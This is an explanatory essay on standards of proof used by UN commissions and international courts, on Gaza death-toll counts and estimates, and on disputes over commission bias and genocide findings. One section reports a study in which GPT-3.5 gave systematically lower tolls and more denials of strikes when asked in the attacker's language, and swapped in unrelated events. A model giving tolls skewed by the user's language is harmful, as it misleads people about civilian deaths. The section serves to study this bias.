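The commission then has to decide whether the evidence it has gathered is strong enough to support a finding. Lawyers use several standards of proof for this, listed here from lowest to highest.

| Standard of proof | Rough meaning | Who uses it, and for what |
|---|---|---|
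| Reasonable suspicion | Reliable material, consistent with other verified facts, tends to show that an event happened or that a person took part | UN commissions on Darfur (2004), Timor-Leste (2006) and Guinea (2009), to identify suspects |
| Reasonable grounds to believe | A sensible and careful person would have reason to believe it | Most UN commissions, for most findings; International Criminal Court judges, to issue an arrest warrant |
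| Balance of probabilities | More likely than not | The UN commission on Libya (2011), for violations; civil courts in many countries |
| Clear and convincing evidence | Well above "more likely than not", but short of near-certainty | The Eritrea–Ethiopia Claims Commission, to hold either state liable for violations of IHL; US courts in some serious civil cases |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | No reasonable alternative remains | Criminal courts, to convict |

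The standards are less distinct in practice than they appear in the table. OHCHR treats the two lowest almost as one, and many lawyers regard them as equivalent. OHCHR lists a 2010 UN mission on Israel's interception of an aid flotilla under the balance of probabilities, yet the mission's members wrote that they "felt sure of their conclusions", which suggests they were much more than 51% confident. Only the balance of probabilities has an obvious number attached, and a commission can have "reasonable grounds to believe" something while a fair-minded reader still has doubts.

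All the mission reports that Ali and colleagues examined used "reasonable grounds to believe" as their standard of proof. OHCHR explains that commissions do not have to establish guilt as courts do. They also work quickly, cannot compel anyone to testify, and may never see the site.

The International Criminal Court requires stronger proof at each stage of a case. Its judges need reasonable grounds to issue an arrest warrant, "substantial grounds" to confirm the charges, and proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict. A warrant for a political leader is therefore roughly as strong as a commission's finding. It is not a ruling that the leader is guilty, because the court must still confirm the charges and convict.

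### The accused party's answer, and the published method

Commissions write to the parties they are investigating to ask for access and information. The UN mission on the 2008–09 Gaza war sent formal notes to governments and published an open call for submissions. Commissions have reached conclusions even when a government refused to cooperate. In such cases, OHCHR suggests relying more on the government's official statements and on informal contacts who can explain its position.

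Russia does not recognise the UN Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine, and had left 39 of its written requests unanswered by the time of the commission's *Report of the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine* (2026), published in March. The commission still examined the defence Russian authorities had given publicly, that they moved children out of eastern Ukraine to protect them from imminent danger. Under international humanitarian law, such an evacuation must be temporary, must have compelling medical or safety reasons, and generally requires the consent of parents or guardians. The commission found that 80% of the children in its cases had not returned, that Russian authorities had placed most of them indefinitely with families or in institutions, and that the authorities had not sought consent. It rejected the defence on those grounds and did not treat Russia's silence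 as an admission.

A commission's final report sets out the kinds of sources it used, how it checked them and which standard of proof it applied. OHCHR considers it important to state the standard explicitly. Readers can check the method but rarely the evidence, because commissions protect witnesses by keeping their names and much of their testimony confidential.

### Genocidal intent and the only reasonable inference

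The International Court of Justice decides disputes between states and doesn't send anyone to prison, but it applies one of the highest standards of proof. It requires evidence of genocide to be "fully conclusive", a phrase from its judgment in Bosnia's case against Serbia, quoted in Just Security's *Proving Genocide*. Few governments write down a plan to destroy a people, so judges usually have to infer the intent from a pattern of conduct. The court accepts that inference only if it is the only reasonable one.

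Suppose a judge has heard all the evidence about an army that burnt a minority's villages and killed many of the people in them. The judge thinks it 70% likely that the army intended to destroy the group and 30% likely that it wanted only to drive the group out. This proves genocidal intent on the balance of probabilities but not beyond reasonable doubt, because an alternative with a 30% chance of being true is reasonable. Requiring an inference to be the only reasonable one is therefore equivalent to applying a very high standard of proof to indirect evidence. Criminal courts apply this test to other facts too, such as whether a prisoner who vanished near an execution site is dead.

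On 19 November 2026 the International Court of Justice found for the first time that a state had committed genocide, in *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026). The judges considered separately whether anything else could explain the Myanmar army's operations in 2017 against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. Myanmar said that it had been fighting an armed group that had attacked police and army posts. The judges accepted that those attacks took place but found many features of the operations "inconsistent" with counter-insurgency, according to the guide *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*. The court was "fully convinced" of the intent to destroy, by nine votes to six. The six dissenters did not doubt that serious violations had occurred, but thought forced displacement and collective punishment were also reasonable explanations.

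Klamberg (2026) points out in *The Only Reasonable Inference* that genocidal intent has to be the only reasonable inference but need not be the only intent. An army can want a people's land and intend to destroy the people to get it. Evidence that it wanted the land therefore helps the defence only if it makes an intent to destroy doubtful. The judges agreed about this but disagreed about the evidence.

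Some lawyers think the court's standard of proof is too high. Opinio Juris' *From Fact Finding to Fact Proving at the ICJ* (2026), published before the judgment, called the court's approach "structurally designed to make genocide findings institutionally rare". Marko Milanovic, in EJIL: Talk!'s *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (2026), considers the standard practically the same as the criminal one and thinks it would apply equally to war crimes and crimes against humanity. The strongest argument for keeping the standard is consistency, because it would be strange if one court found a genocide that another, judging the people who carried it out, could not.

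Commissions, governments and human rights organisations are not bound by the test, because it comes from a standard of proof they do not use. A commission can find reasonable grounds to believe that a genocide is under way while accepting that a court might disagree. Likewise, a user who is told that "no court has found genocide" learns the state of the proceedings but very little about what happened.

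Commissions still sometimes use the court's language, which causes confusion. In September 2025 the UN commission on the Occupied Palestinian Territory and Israel found that Israel was committing genocide in Gaza, which Israel denies. The commission said it applied the reasonable grounds standard, but it also called some of its evidence fully conclusive and genocidal intent the only reasonable inference, so readers can't tell which standard it believed it had met.

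### How commissions word their findings

Commissions hardly ever give a probability. They show how sure they are mostly through their verbs, which vary widely in the two Ukraine reports. The commission "has concluded" that the drone attacks along the Dnipro amount to the crime against humanity of murder. It found "no indication of any military presence" near the places attacked, which is a little weaker than saying there was none. It attributes the figure of more than 200 civilians killed to local authorities. In the 2026 report, some placements of Ukrainian children "appear, indeed, to be adoptions". Interviews with 85 Russian deserters "suggest" that violence by commanders against their own soldiers is widespread and systematic.

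The commission also investigated Russian authorities' allegation that Ukrainian drones had attacked civilians in areas under Russian occupation, but was "unable to conclude its investigation due to lack of access to the territory". It also cited the danger to witnesses and Russia's failure to answer its questions. Russia had made the allegation and controlled much of the evidence. The commission's wording leaves the allegation open and shows readers what would have to change before anyone could settle it.

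The UN fact-finding mission on Sudan used firmer wording for some crimes than for others. The Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary force at war with Sudan's army, captured El Fasher in October 2025 after an 18-month siege. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Body Finds Hallmarks of Genocide in Darfur* (2026), the mission concluded that the RSF had committed war crimes and crimes against humanity. The mission was more tentative about genocide, calling the killings "indicators of a genocidal path" and writing elsewhere in its report that the RSF's acts and inferred intent "present indications pointing to genocide" (UN Fact-Finding Mission for the Sudan, 2026).

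Mishra (2026) reports in *Sudan*, for UN News, that the mission found the evidence establishes at least three of the underlying acts of genocide. The mission was more careful about the intent that would make those acts genocide. Mona Rishmawi, one of its members, then went further in public, saying the evidence "leaves only one reasonable inference", that the RSF intended to destroy the Zaghawa and Fur communities in El Fasher (Tamil Guardian, *UN investigators warn RSF assault on El Fasher bears ‘hallmarks of genocide’*). A journalist who wrote "UN investigators find genocide in Darfur" could therefore cite Rishmawi more easily than the report.

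### One low standard for very different findings

A claim that a government planned at the highest level to drive out a population is much graver than a claim that a shell hit a house, and it needs far more evidence. Yet a commission may make both findings on "reasonable grounds to believe", and journalists then report both in headlines as things that "the UN found". Myanmar made a version of this complaint at the International Court of Justice, where its lawyers said that the UN fact-finding mission was biased and that its conclusions did not meet the standard of proof for genocide, according to The Financial Express' *Rohingya survivors expect UN's highest court to find Myanmar committed genocide*.

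A finding that depends on several others can be much less certain than any of them. Suppose a commission has to establish that an attack happened, that a particular army carried it out, that the army was aiming at civilians, and that it was following a policy. If each point is 80% likely and the points are independent, the chance that all four are true is 0.8⁴, or about 41%, so the final conclusion is more likely false than true. In practice the points usually support each other, since a hundred similar attacks are evidence of both aim and policy, so the real figure may be much higher. If a commission states only one standard of proof for the whole report, readers have to guess how certain the combined finding is.

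Strong wording can make it harder to tell which standard of proof a report uses. The Ukraine commission, which also uses the reasonable-grounds standard, wrote that live cameras on the drones left "no doubt about the knowledge and intent of the perpetrators". The evidence may well justify that sentence, since drone operators could see whom they were following. But Ali and colleagues list "no doubt" among the phrases that signal a high standard of proof, and a reader could assume that the whole report applies that standard.

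Defenders reply that a commission's findings are meant to start investigations and trials, and that nobody goes to prison because of them. They also argue that a higher standard would reward governments for keeping investigators out, because a commission with less access to evidence could state less as fact. The standard is also a minimum. A commission can have far more evidence than it needs, and its choice of verb often shows when it does.

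The Myanmar judgment gives this reply some support. According to Milanovic, the court treated the fact-finding mission's reports with some caution because of the lower standard, but found the mission's method rigorous and its reports on the whole more credible than similar sources in earlier cases. It gave considerable weight to evidence from a second UN body, the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar (IIMM), which had collected it to the criminal standard. In *ICJ*, its account of the case, the IIMM attributes this to its demanding methodology. The judges could use the mission's work because they knew how it had reached its findings, and they tested those findings against other evidence.

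OHCHR writes that a commission's standard of proof may depend on the information it can obtain. The defence is less convincing here, because a standard that drops when evidence is scarce protects readers least when mistakes are most likely. The International Court of Justice requires more certainty for more serious allegations, which makes more sense for readers who will never see the evidence behind a finding.

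A commission can also grade the evidence for each finding. In its 1993 report, the UN-backed truth commission for El Salvador labelled this evidence "overwhelming", "substantial" or "sufficient", with "sufficient" meaning that more evidence supported the finding than contradicted it. Readers could see which of the commission's accusations had weaker evidence.

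## Death tolls: reported, verified and estimated figures

Naming the source of a death toll, as the UN commission on Ukraine did, helps readers, but they also need to know how the number was produced.

A reported toll is the figure that a government, ministry or armed group announces. It appears quickly and usually covers the whole war, but it leaves out deaths its compilers never heard about, and outsiders may be unable to check it. A verified count includes a death only once someone has confirmed it by a stated method, so it is normally a minimum. A statistical estimate is meant to include unrecorded deaths, but it can't identify the people who died, and its accuracy depends on its assumptions.

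### Gaza's figures side by side

By 5 December 2026 the Ministry of Health in Gaza had reported 74,812 deaths, according to *Gaza death toll surges to 74,812 since onset of Israeli aggression* (2026) by WAFA, the official Palestinian news agency. The economist Michael Spagat told the German broadcaster DW that outsiders can check the ministry's list, which includes names, ID numbers, ages and sexes. The toll doesn't separate civilians from fighters.

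*Reported impact snapshot* (2026), from the UN's humanitarian office, OCHA, names the source of any figure the UN has not yet verified. The ministry has not fully identified everyone in its total, and the snapshot's breakdowns of the dead cover only people whom the ministry had fully identified by 31 December 2025. Anyone who applies a percentage from those breakdowns to the whole toll assumes that the unidentified dead were similar to the identified dead.

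Counts of Palestinians killed in Gaza since the ceasefire of October 2025 show how a verified figure can differ from a reported one. Palestine News Network's *1,369 Palestinians Killed in Gaza Since Cease-Fire Took Effect, Medical Sources Say* (2026) appeared in September, and WAFA's *UN documents killings of 1,076 Palestinians in Gaza since ceasefire last October* (2026) gave a lower figure a month later. Both can be accurate, because an office that counts only the killings it has documented will usually lag behind reported totals.

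Three studies have estimated violent deaths over earlier periods. *Traumatic injury mortality in the Gaza Strip* (Jamaluddine, Abukmail and colleagues, 2025) compared three lists of the dead. *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (Dulce Rubio, Kennedy and Jewell, 2026) re-analysed the same lists. *Violent and non-violent death tolls for the Gaza conflict* (Spagat, Pedersen and colleagues, 2026) used a household survey.

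| Deaths in Gaza | Up to | Source and method | Reported toll for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74,812 | 5 December 2026 | Ministry of Health; reported toll | |
| 1,076, since the ceasefire only | October 2026 | UN; documented killings | 1,369 in September 2026 (medical sources) |
| 64,260 (55,298 to 78,525) | 30 June 2024 | Jamaluddine and colleagues; estimate from three lists | 37,877 (ministry) |
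| 59,441 (50,708 to 68,173) | 30 June 2024 | Dulce Rubio and colleagues; re-analysis of those lists | 37,877 (ministry) |
| 75,200 (63,600 to 86,800) | 5 January 2025 | Spagat and colleagues; household survey | 49,090 (ministry) |

The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. They allow for chance, such as which households the interviewers happened to visit, but not for a faulty method.

The survey's estimate of 75,200 violent deaths runs to January 2025, and the ministry's total of 74,812 is from 23 months later. The survey suggests that the ministry had missed about a third of violent deaths by January 2025. A chatbot that found both figures on the web could easily overlook the dates and tell a user that a scientific study had confirmed the ministry's total.

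The figures in the table also leave out people who died because the war deprived them of food, clean water or medical care. The household survey estimated those deaths separately, at 8,540 more non-violent deaths than would have been expected without the war. *Counting the dead in Gaza* (2024), a letter to *The Lancet* by Khatib, McKee and Yusuf, gives a much larger figure of 186,000. They took the 37,396 deaths reported at the time and assumed four indirect deaths for each direct one, a ratio they considered conservative compared with other recent wars. They wrote that it was "not implausible" that the war would cause that many deaths. Their figure is a projection, not a count of people who had already died. The survey found a ratio far below four to one by January 2025, although Spagat and colleagues think it has probably risen since, because famine followed in Gaza City.

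### Estimating the deaths on neither list

Suppose a hospital lists 600 people killed in a town, a charity collects 500 names from families, and 300 names are on both lists. The hospital has therefore recorded 300 of the charity's 500 names, or 60%. If the charity's names are a fair sample of all the dead, the hospital has recorded about 60% of all the dead as well, and 600 is 60% of 1,000. The usual formula multiplies the two lists and divides by the overlap:

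600 × 500 / 300 = 1,000 deaths

Together the lists contain 600 + 500 − 300 = 800 different people, so 200 of the dead are on neither.

Biologists developed this method, capture–recapture, to count animals. It works if nobody joins or leaves the population between the two counts, everyone is equally likely to be on a given list, being on one list doesn't change the chance of being on the other, and the researchers match the names correctly. In wars, all of these conditions tend to fail except perhaps the first, since the set of people who died in a past period doesn't change.

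Suppose 1,000 people died, but the charity got many of its names from the hospital's mortuary. The overlap might then be 400, and the formula would give 600 × 500 / 400 = 750, which is too low. *Deaths, injuries and detentions during civil demonstrations in Sudan* acknowledges a problem of this kind, because two of its lists drew on social media. If the charity had instead looked for families whose relatives never reached a hospital, the overlap might be 200, and the estimate would be 1,500. Poor matching also pushes the estimate up. If the researchers miss 30 of the 300 matches because the names are spelled differently, the estimate rises to 1,111.

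### The three lists from Gaza

Jamaluddine and colleagues used 22,347 names from the ministry's hospital records, 7,581 from an online survey in which the ministry asked people to report deaths, and 3,190 from obituaries on social media. After removing duplicates, they had 29,271 people. The simple formula gives about 80,000 deaths from the hospital records and the survey, 52,000 from the hospital records and the obituaries, and 44,000 from the survey and the obituaries. Because these estimates differ so much, at least some of the formula's conditions must have failed.

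Elder of Ziyon (2025), a pro-Israel blog, argued that the ministry had created its survey to catch deaths missing from the hospital records. That would make the overlap between the two lists too small and the estimate too high. Dulce Rubio and colleagues' counts for each combination of lists support the objection. Among people with an obituary, the survey included 14% of those in the hospital records and 19% of those who were not.

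But the blog was wrong to say that the analysis assumed the lists were independent. A third list lets statisticians measure how far the other two depend on each other and correct for it. Among people with obituaries, the survey favoured those missing from the hospital records. If it did so to the same degree among people without obituaries, the estimate from the raw counts falls from about 80,000 to about 65,000. Jamaluddine and colleagues fitted several models that allowed for such links, took age and sex into account, and averaged the results to reach 64,260. Nobody can check from the lists alone whether people without obituaries follow the same pattern.

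Other criticisms are harder to answer. Spagat and colleagues point out that two of the three lists came from the ministry, so the result was not fully independent of the ministry's data, and that the confidence intervals of the plausible models ran from 47,457 to 88,332. Dulce Rubio and colleagues object to averaging models that make conflicting assumptions, since at most one of them can be right. A commentator on the site eRaider argues that families had reasons to report relatives who had fled, disappeared or died of other causes. Such false names would probably appear on only one list, which would raise the estimate. Even so, the lowest of the figures above, 44,000, is higher than the ministry's 37,877.

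### A survey of 2,000 households

Spagat and colleagues used a household survey rather than lists of the dead. In the week to 5 January 2025, their interviewers visited 2,000 households in Gaza and asked who had lived there on 6 October 2023 and what had happened to each person. They recorded 393 violent deaths among 9,729 people, so each recorded death represents roughly 190 violent deaths in the population.

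Parts of this design make the estimate too low. Nobody could answer for a household with no surviving adult, and the researchers counted an estimated 12,200 missing people as alive. The interviewers also couldn't enter Northern Gaza, Gaza City or Rafah, where the danger may have been greater, so they interviewed people displaced from there.

Critics mostly argue that the estimate is too high. The demographer Sergio DellaPergola and the independent researcher Mark Zlochin wrote that interviewers had covered only small parts of their assigned areas, according to Ynet's *Top demographers challenge Gaza mortality study, warn of possible double counting*. One team recorded 100 of the 393 deaths. The survey's researchers attribute this to the team's work in heavily bombed areas and in shelters that gave priority to bereaved families. Critics replied in The Jewish Chronicle that the paper shows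 no sign that anyone flagged the anomaly during the survey, though the researchers say they noticed and discussed it early.

Without that team's data, the estimate drops to 64,100, with a range of 54,100 to 74,100. The whole range is above the ministry's 49,090. But if all the teams had covered their areas badly, leaving out one team would not solve the problem.

Israel has questioned the ministry's tallies because Hamas controls it. Daily Sabah's *Study puts Gaza death toll over 75,000, challenges inflation claims* (2026) reports that a senior Israeli officer told Israeli media in January 2026 that the tallies were broadly accurate, but that the army later said this did not reflect official data. *Accounting for uncertainty in conflict mortality estimation* (2025), by Gómez-Ugarte, Chen and colleagues, notes that recent studies found no evidence of systematic over-reporting by the ministry.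 The lists and the survey have different weaknesses, but both suggest that the ministry's total was too low. An undercount is therefore much more likely than an overcount, though its size is uncertain.

### The same airstrike in two languages

Users also ask about single airstrikes, which get far less coverage than the war as a whole. In *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*, Steinert and Kazenwadel (2025) randomly selected 50 Israeli airstrikes on Palestinians and 50 Turkish airstrikes on Kurds from a database of conflict events. They gave GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, the place and date of each strike, such as the Nuseirat refugee camp on 21 August 2014, and asked how many people had died. They asked about the Israeli strikes in Hebrew and Arabic and about the Turkish strikes in Turkish and Kurdish, repeating each question 50 times in each language.

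The model gave lower tolls in the attacker's language. The average gap was 34% (±11 percentage points) between Hebrew and Arabic, and 33% (±12) between Turkish and Kurdish. These are percentages of the midpoint between the two languages' figures. For example, a 34% gap could mean 83 deaths in Hebrew and 117 in Arabic.

The model was also more likely to deny that the strike had happened, or to describe another event, when asked in the attacker's language. Steinert and Kazenwadel counted 50 such answers in Hebrew and 52 in Turkish, compared with seven in Arabic and none in Kurdish. Counting these answers as zero deaths would widen the average gap to more than 50%. When the researchers asked more generally what had happened in each strike, the Arabic answers mentioned civilian casualties more than twice as often as the Hebrew ones.

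For the strikes with press coverage, the Hebrew and Arabic answers both gave higher death tolls than Arabic news reports from the days after each strike, which roughly matched the database. Answers in both languages therefore exaggerated the tolls, and the Arabic answers did so more.

Steinert and Kazenwadel think this happened because the model could not connect a little-known strike with its death toll. It gave the toll of a better-known attack, or a cumulative toll for many attacks, which was usually larger. When asked in Turkish about airstrikes on Kurds, for example, it often described 13 dead Turkish soldiers in a cave. This seems to be a garbled version of a 2021 event in which the PKK, a Kurdish armed group, executed 13 Turkish captives. Different attacks are well known in different languages, so the substitutions also vary by language.

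The model may have few other sources to draw on in the attacker's language. The researchers found a Turkish news report with a death toll for only one of the 50 Turkish strikes. Their explanation fits the evidence, but they inferred it from the model's answers and press coverage without examining the training text. Their news archive also had no Hebrew or Kurdish sources for comparison.

They also asked GPT-4 about ten strikes from each conflict and found the same pattern, though GPT-4 gave fewer exact numbers. Both models are now several generations old, and no one appears to have published a rerun on current ones. Chupilkin's test of current models in 112 languages measured which side they favoured, not the death tolls they gave. *Naming places makes AI models fabricate disaster damage* (2026) covers a related problem with disasters. Web search should help when the chatbot can find press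 coverage of a strike, but a search in Turkish for a strike that no Turkish newspaper reported could still bring up the wrong event.

### What to include in an answer about a death toll

A defensible answer gives the figure, its date, its source, who it counts, and whether it is more likely to be too low or too high. If asked how many people have died in Gaza, a model could answer that by 5 December 2026 the Ministry of Health, which is part of the Hamas-led administration, had reported 74,812 deaths, including both civilians and fighters. It could add that this toll covers violent deaths and is probably too low, because a household survey estimated 75,200 violent deaths by January 2025, when the ministry's figure was 49,090.

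The model should not scale up the current toll by the same proportion. Doing so would give about 115,000, but it assumes the ministry is still missing the same share of deaths. The ministry has had almost two years to recover bodies and register earlier deaths.

Giving both numbers is safer than giving a percentage. The ministry's 49,090 is 35% lower than the survey's estimate, but the estimate is 53% higher than the ministry's figure. HonestReporting, a pro-Israel media monitor, had some reason to complain that major outlets had blurred the line between modelled and confirmed deaths, but it described the estimate as "roughly one-third higher" than official figures. The University of Zurich's *User Language Distorts ChatGPT Information on Armed Conflicts* makes a similar error in reporting that ChatGPT's tolls were 34% higher in Arabic than in Hebrew. In the example of 83 and 117 deaths,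 the Arabic figure is 41% higher. Dulce Rubio and colleagues write that deaths exceeded the official count by about 26%, although their own estimate is 57% above it. A model that copies a percentage from an abstract or press release can repeat these errors even if it has found the right source.

Whether a toll is likely to be too high or too low also depends on the kind of toll. Gaza's total for the whole war is probably too low because the collapse of the health system has disrupted the registration of deaths, as UN Women's *The cost of war in Gaza on women and girls* (2026) explains. A toll from the first hours after a single explosion can easily be too high, as the figure of 500 dead at al-Ahli almost certainly was.

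## How far commissions, courts and their findings can be relied on

A reader who doubts a death toll can compare it with a second list or a survey. Findings about who ordered an attack, or why, are harder to check, so readers depend more on the body that made them. When a UN commission accuses a government, the government usually answers that the commission was biased, poorly informed or political from the start. Some of these objections are well founded, but they weaken some kinds of findings more than others.

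### Which wars get a commission

The 47 governments on the UN Human Rights Council, which creates most commissions of inquiry, vote on which wars to investigate. In October 2021 they voted by 21 to 18, with seven abstentions, against renewing the investigation of the war in Yemen, although the war was still going on. It was the first draft resolution to fail in the Council's 15-year history. The investigators had reported possible war crimes by all the main parties, including the coalition led by Saudi Arabia, and human rights organisations said that Saudi Arabia had lobbied hard to end the investigation. Israel is the only country whose conduct has its own permanent item on the Council's agenda.

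Defenders of the Council reply that a crime is still real even if another went uninvestigated, and that prosecutors choose their cases too. They are right about any single finding, but the choice of which wars to investigate distorts comparisons between them. A model that has many UN findings about Gaza and almost none about Yemen after 2021 could easily give users the impression that abuses in Yemen had declined, when the findings stopped because the investigators' mandate ended.

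### The Goldstone report

The Council can also write an accusation into an inquiry's mandate. On 12 January 2009, during a three-week Israeli offensive in Gaza, it ordered an inquiry into violations "by the occupying Power, Israel, against the Palestinian people". That wording left out the rockets Palestinian groups were firing into Israel. Mary Robinson, a former UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, declined to lead the mission because she considered the resolution one-sided. Richard Goldstone, a South African judge and former chief prosecutor of the tribunals for Yugoslavia and Rwanda, accepted only after the Council's president agreed to a mandate covering all violations connected with the offensive. The Council never formally amended its resolution.

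Israel refused to cooperate, citing the original wording. The mission's four members entered Gaza from Egypt, examined 36 incidents there, and heard Israeli witnesses in Geneva. They noticed that people in Gaza seemed reluctant to talk about Palestinian fighters, and accepted that fear of reprisals might be the reason. They therefore had little evidence of what Palestinian fighters had done inside Gaza or, without Israel's records, of what Israeli commanders had intended.

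In September 2009 the mission accused both sides of war crimes and possibly crimes against humanity. Palestinian groups had fired rockets and mortars at towns in southern Israel. The mission concluded that Israeli forces had attacked civilians directly in 11 incidents, and that the offensive as a whole was "designed to punish, humiliate and terrorize a civilian population". In the deadliest incident, soldiers gathered about 100 members of the al-Samouni family in one house, and the next morning Israeli fire hit the house and killed more than 20.

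Goldstone later changed his mind about part of this. In April 2011 he wrote in the Washington Post that if he had known earlier what he knew now, the report "would have been a different document". He wrote that Israeli military investigations indicated that Israel had not intentionally targeted civilians "as a matter of policy", and that in the al-Samouni case a commander had apparently misread a drone image. He explained that the mission had inferred intent where it had no evidence for any other reasonable conclusion. He kept his accusations against Hamas, which he said had investigated nothing.

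The other three members, Christine Chinkin, Hina Jilani and Desmond Travers, answered in the Guardian two weeks later that "nothing of substance has appeared" to change the findings about any party. Goldstone had cited a UN expert committee, chaired by Mary McGowan Davis, which credited Israel with devoting significant resources to investigating over 400 allegations. His colleagues pointed out that the same committee had found no sign that Israel was investigating the people who designed and ordered the offensive. Goldstone told the Associated Press that he thought the report needed only one correction, about Israel's intent, and that he would not ask the UN to withdraw it. In 2012 the Israeli military closed the al-Samouni case without charges.

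Nobody in this exchange disputed that Israeli forces had killed the family. They disagreed about whether the commander had meant to kill civilians, and the legal classification of the strike depends heavily on that. Israel's explanation came from the accused army and no outside body tested it, so it doesn't settle the question of intent. But it does expose a weak step in the mission's reasoning. The mission took the lack of an innocent explanation as evidence of intent, when the only people who could have supplied one were refusing to talk to it.

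A model would be wrong to tell a user that Goldstone had retracted the report. It would also mislead the user if it quoted the report on Israeli intent without adding that Goldstone, who chaired the mission, no longer stood by that part.

Later mandates are more even-handed, though critics still object to them. The 2021 mandate for the Occupied Palestinian Territory and Israel covers all alleged violations but has no end date. The 2022 mandate for Ukraine covers all violations "in the context of the aggression against Ukraine by the Russian Federation". That wording names an aggressor but doesn't limit whose conduct the commission may examine. In 2023 the commission reported that Ukrainian forces had shot and tortured Russian prisoners.

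### Commissioners accused of bias

Before Chinkin joined the Goldstone mission, she signed a letter to the Sunday Times that described Israel's offensive as aggression and some of its conduct as prima facie war crimes. Goldstone conceded that the letter would have been a ground for disqualification in a judicial inquiry, but said that a fact-finding mission was different. That is not a very good answer, because newspapers and governments treat such findings much as they treat a judgment.

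William Schabas, who chaired the inquiry into the 2014 Gaza war, resigned in February 2015 after Israel complained that he had once done paid legal work for the Palestine Liberation Organization. Mary McGowan Davis replaced him, and the inquiry found possible war crimes by both sides. Israel still rejected the report. Miloon Kothari, a member of the commission created in 2021, said in a 2022 interview that "the Jewish lobby" or particular organisations largely controlled social media. He apologised but stayed, and was one of the three members who later found that Israel had committed genocide in Gaza.

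A general complaint of bias is weak evidence, because governments complain about fair and unfair investigators alike. At the International Court of Justice, Myanmar's lawyers questioned the qualifications and impartiality of the UN mission's staff, according to Burma Task Force, a campaign group for the Rohingya. The judges still found the mission's method rigorous. AFP's *Myanmar says international court's genocide ruling unfair* (2026) reports that Myanmar's government then called the judgment unfair too. Specific charges, like those against Kothari and Chinkin, are much more informative.

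Readers who distrust a commission have more reason to discount its findings on intent than its findings on events. A commissioner's prejudice can influence how the commission interprets a minister's speech or an army's aims far more than it can influence the recorded date of a strike or the count of ruined houses visible in satellite images.

### Access and delay

The inquiries into Ukraine and Sudan differ in access and political support. The Council created the Ukraine commission by 32 votes to 2, with 13 abstentions, and Ukraine lets its investigators in. The Council created the Sudan mission by only 19 votes to 16, with 12 abstentions. Sudan's government opposed the mission, has called it political and has not let it into the country, so the investigators have worked mostly from neighbouring countries and with evidence gathered remotely.

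Findings can also be distorted when investigators have better access to one side. The Ukraine commission can examine the site of a Russian drone attack, but it could not finish its inquiry into alleged Ukrainian drone attacks in occupied areas because Russia kept it out. Nearly all the crimes in its findings are by Russian forces. Those forces may well commit most of the crimes in the war, since they occupy towns and hold many civilians prisoner, but counting the findings is not a reliable way to measure how large the difference is. In Sudan, investigators lack access to territory held by either side, but they still concluded that both the army and the Rapid Support Forces had committed war crimes.

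Commissions argue that a government should not benefit from shutting investigators out, but that doesn't supply the missing evidence. Courts face the same problem. According to the IIMM, the judges in The Gambia's case against Myanmar found that Myanmar had violated their 2020 order to preserve evidence. But the judges could hear each state's lawyers challenge the other side's material, which commissions rarely can. They heard three witnesses and an expert for The Gambia and one witness for Myanmar.

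For a chatbot, the most important objection to relying on commissions and courts is that they are slow. The UN mission on Myanmar published its main findings a year after the army's operations of August 2017, and the court gave judgment more than nine years after them. The UN commission reached its conclusion on genocide in Gaza 23 months into the war. People who ask a chatbot about a strike usually want an answer the same week, and for most strikes no commission will ever publish findings. Quick findings can still be reliable, though. In 2009 a UN commission reported on a massacre in a stadium in Guinea within three months, and a court confirmed its main conclusions 15 years later.

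### The dispute over genocide in Gaza

On 16 September 2025 the UN commission concluded that Israel had committed four of the five acts that can amount to genocide: killing, causing serious harm, imposing conditions of life meant to destroy the group, and imposing measures to prevent births. It based the last finding on an attack on Gaza's largest fertility clinic, which destroyed about 4,000 embryos. It inferred intent from statements by Israeli leaders and from the army's conduct, including the siege, the destruction of the health system and the killing of children.

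Israel's foreign ministry called the report false, described its authors as Hamas proxies and said they had relied on Hamas's claims. Israel's lawyers say its aims have always been to eliminate Hamas's military and governing capabilities, according to The Citizen, a South African newspaper. Israel points to the aid it let in and to its evacuation warnings, including phone calls before bombing, as evidence that it did not intend to destroy a people. It also argues that its leaders' harshest statements were about Hamas.

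The commission's supporters reply that Israel later bombed areas it had told people to flee to, and that Israel could both want to defeat Hamas and intend to destroy the Palestinians in Gaza as a group. The siege is harder to explain as a military measure than the air strikes. Israel says it restricted aid because Hamas was stealing it. One of the main factual disputes is whether that explains the extent of the restrictions.

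The bodies that have taken a position used different standards of proof, and some have stated none.

| Body | Position on whether Israel committed genocide | Standard of proof |
|---|---|---|
| UN commission | Yes | Reasonable grounds, though it also used some of the court's stricter wording |
| International Court of Justice | Not yet decided | Fully conclusive evidence for a final judgment |
| International Criminal Court | Not considered; it issued warrants in 2024 for other crimes | Reasonable grounds, for a warrant |
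| Amnesty International | Yes | "Sufficient basis to conclude", a phrase of its own |
| International Association of Genocide Scholars | Yes | None stated |
| Governments of Israel and the United States | No | None stated |

In its main report, published in December 2024, Amnesty said the court usually reads the "only reasonable inference" test too narrowly for a crime committed during a war. Critics accused Amnesty of changing the definition of genocide to fit the case. Amnesty's own Israeli branch rejected the conclusion that Israel was committing genocide, although it thought Israel might have committed other serious crimes. Amnesty's *South Africa ICJ Submission Must Spur States to Press Israel* (2026) again describes Israel's conduct as genocide.

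Governments are poor guides here because so many have something at stake. The United States, Israel's main arms supplier, told the court that the genocide allegation was false and that there was no evidence of the necessary intent, according to Particle.news' *Israel Files ICJ Counter-Memorial as U.S. Intervenes in South Africa’s Genocide Case*. AFP's *Germany urges top UN court to toss out Gaza genocide case* (2026) reports that Germany is defending itself against Nicaragua's claim that it facilitated genocide by supporting Israel. Britain said in September 2025 that it had not concluded that Israel had genocidal intent, which is weaker than a denial. Turkey, Brazil, Spain's prime minister and South Africa, which is suing Israel, have all called the war a genocide. None of these governments has published an investigation comparable to the commission's.

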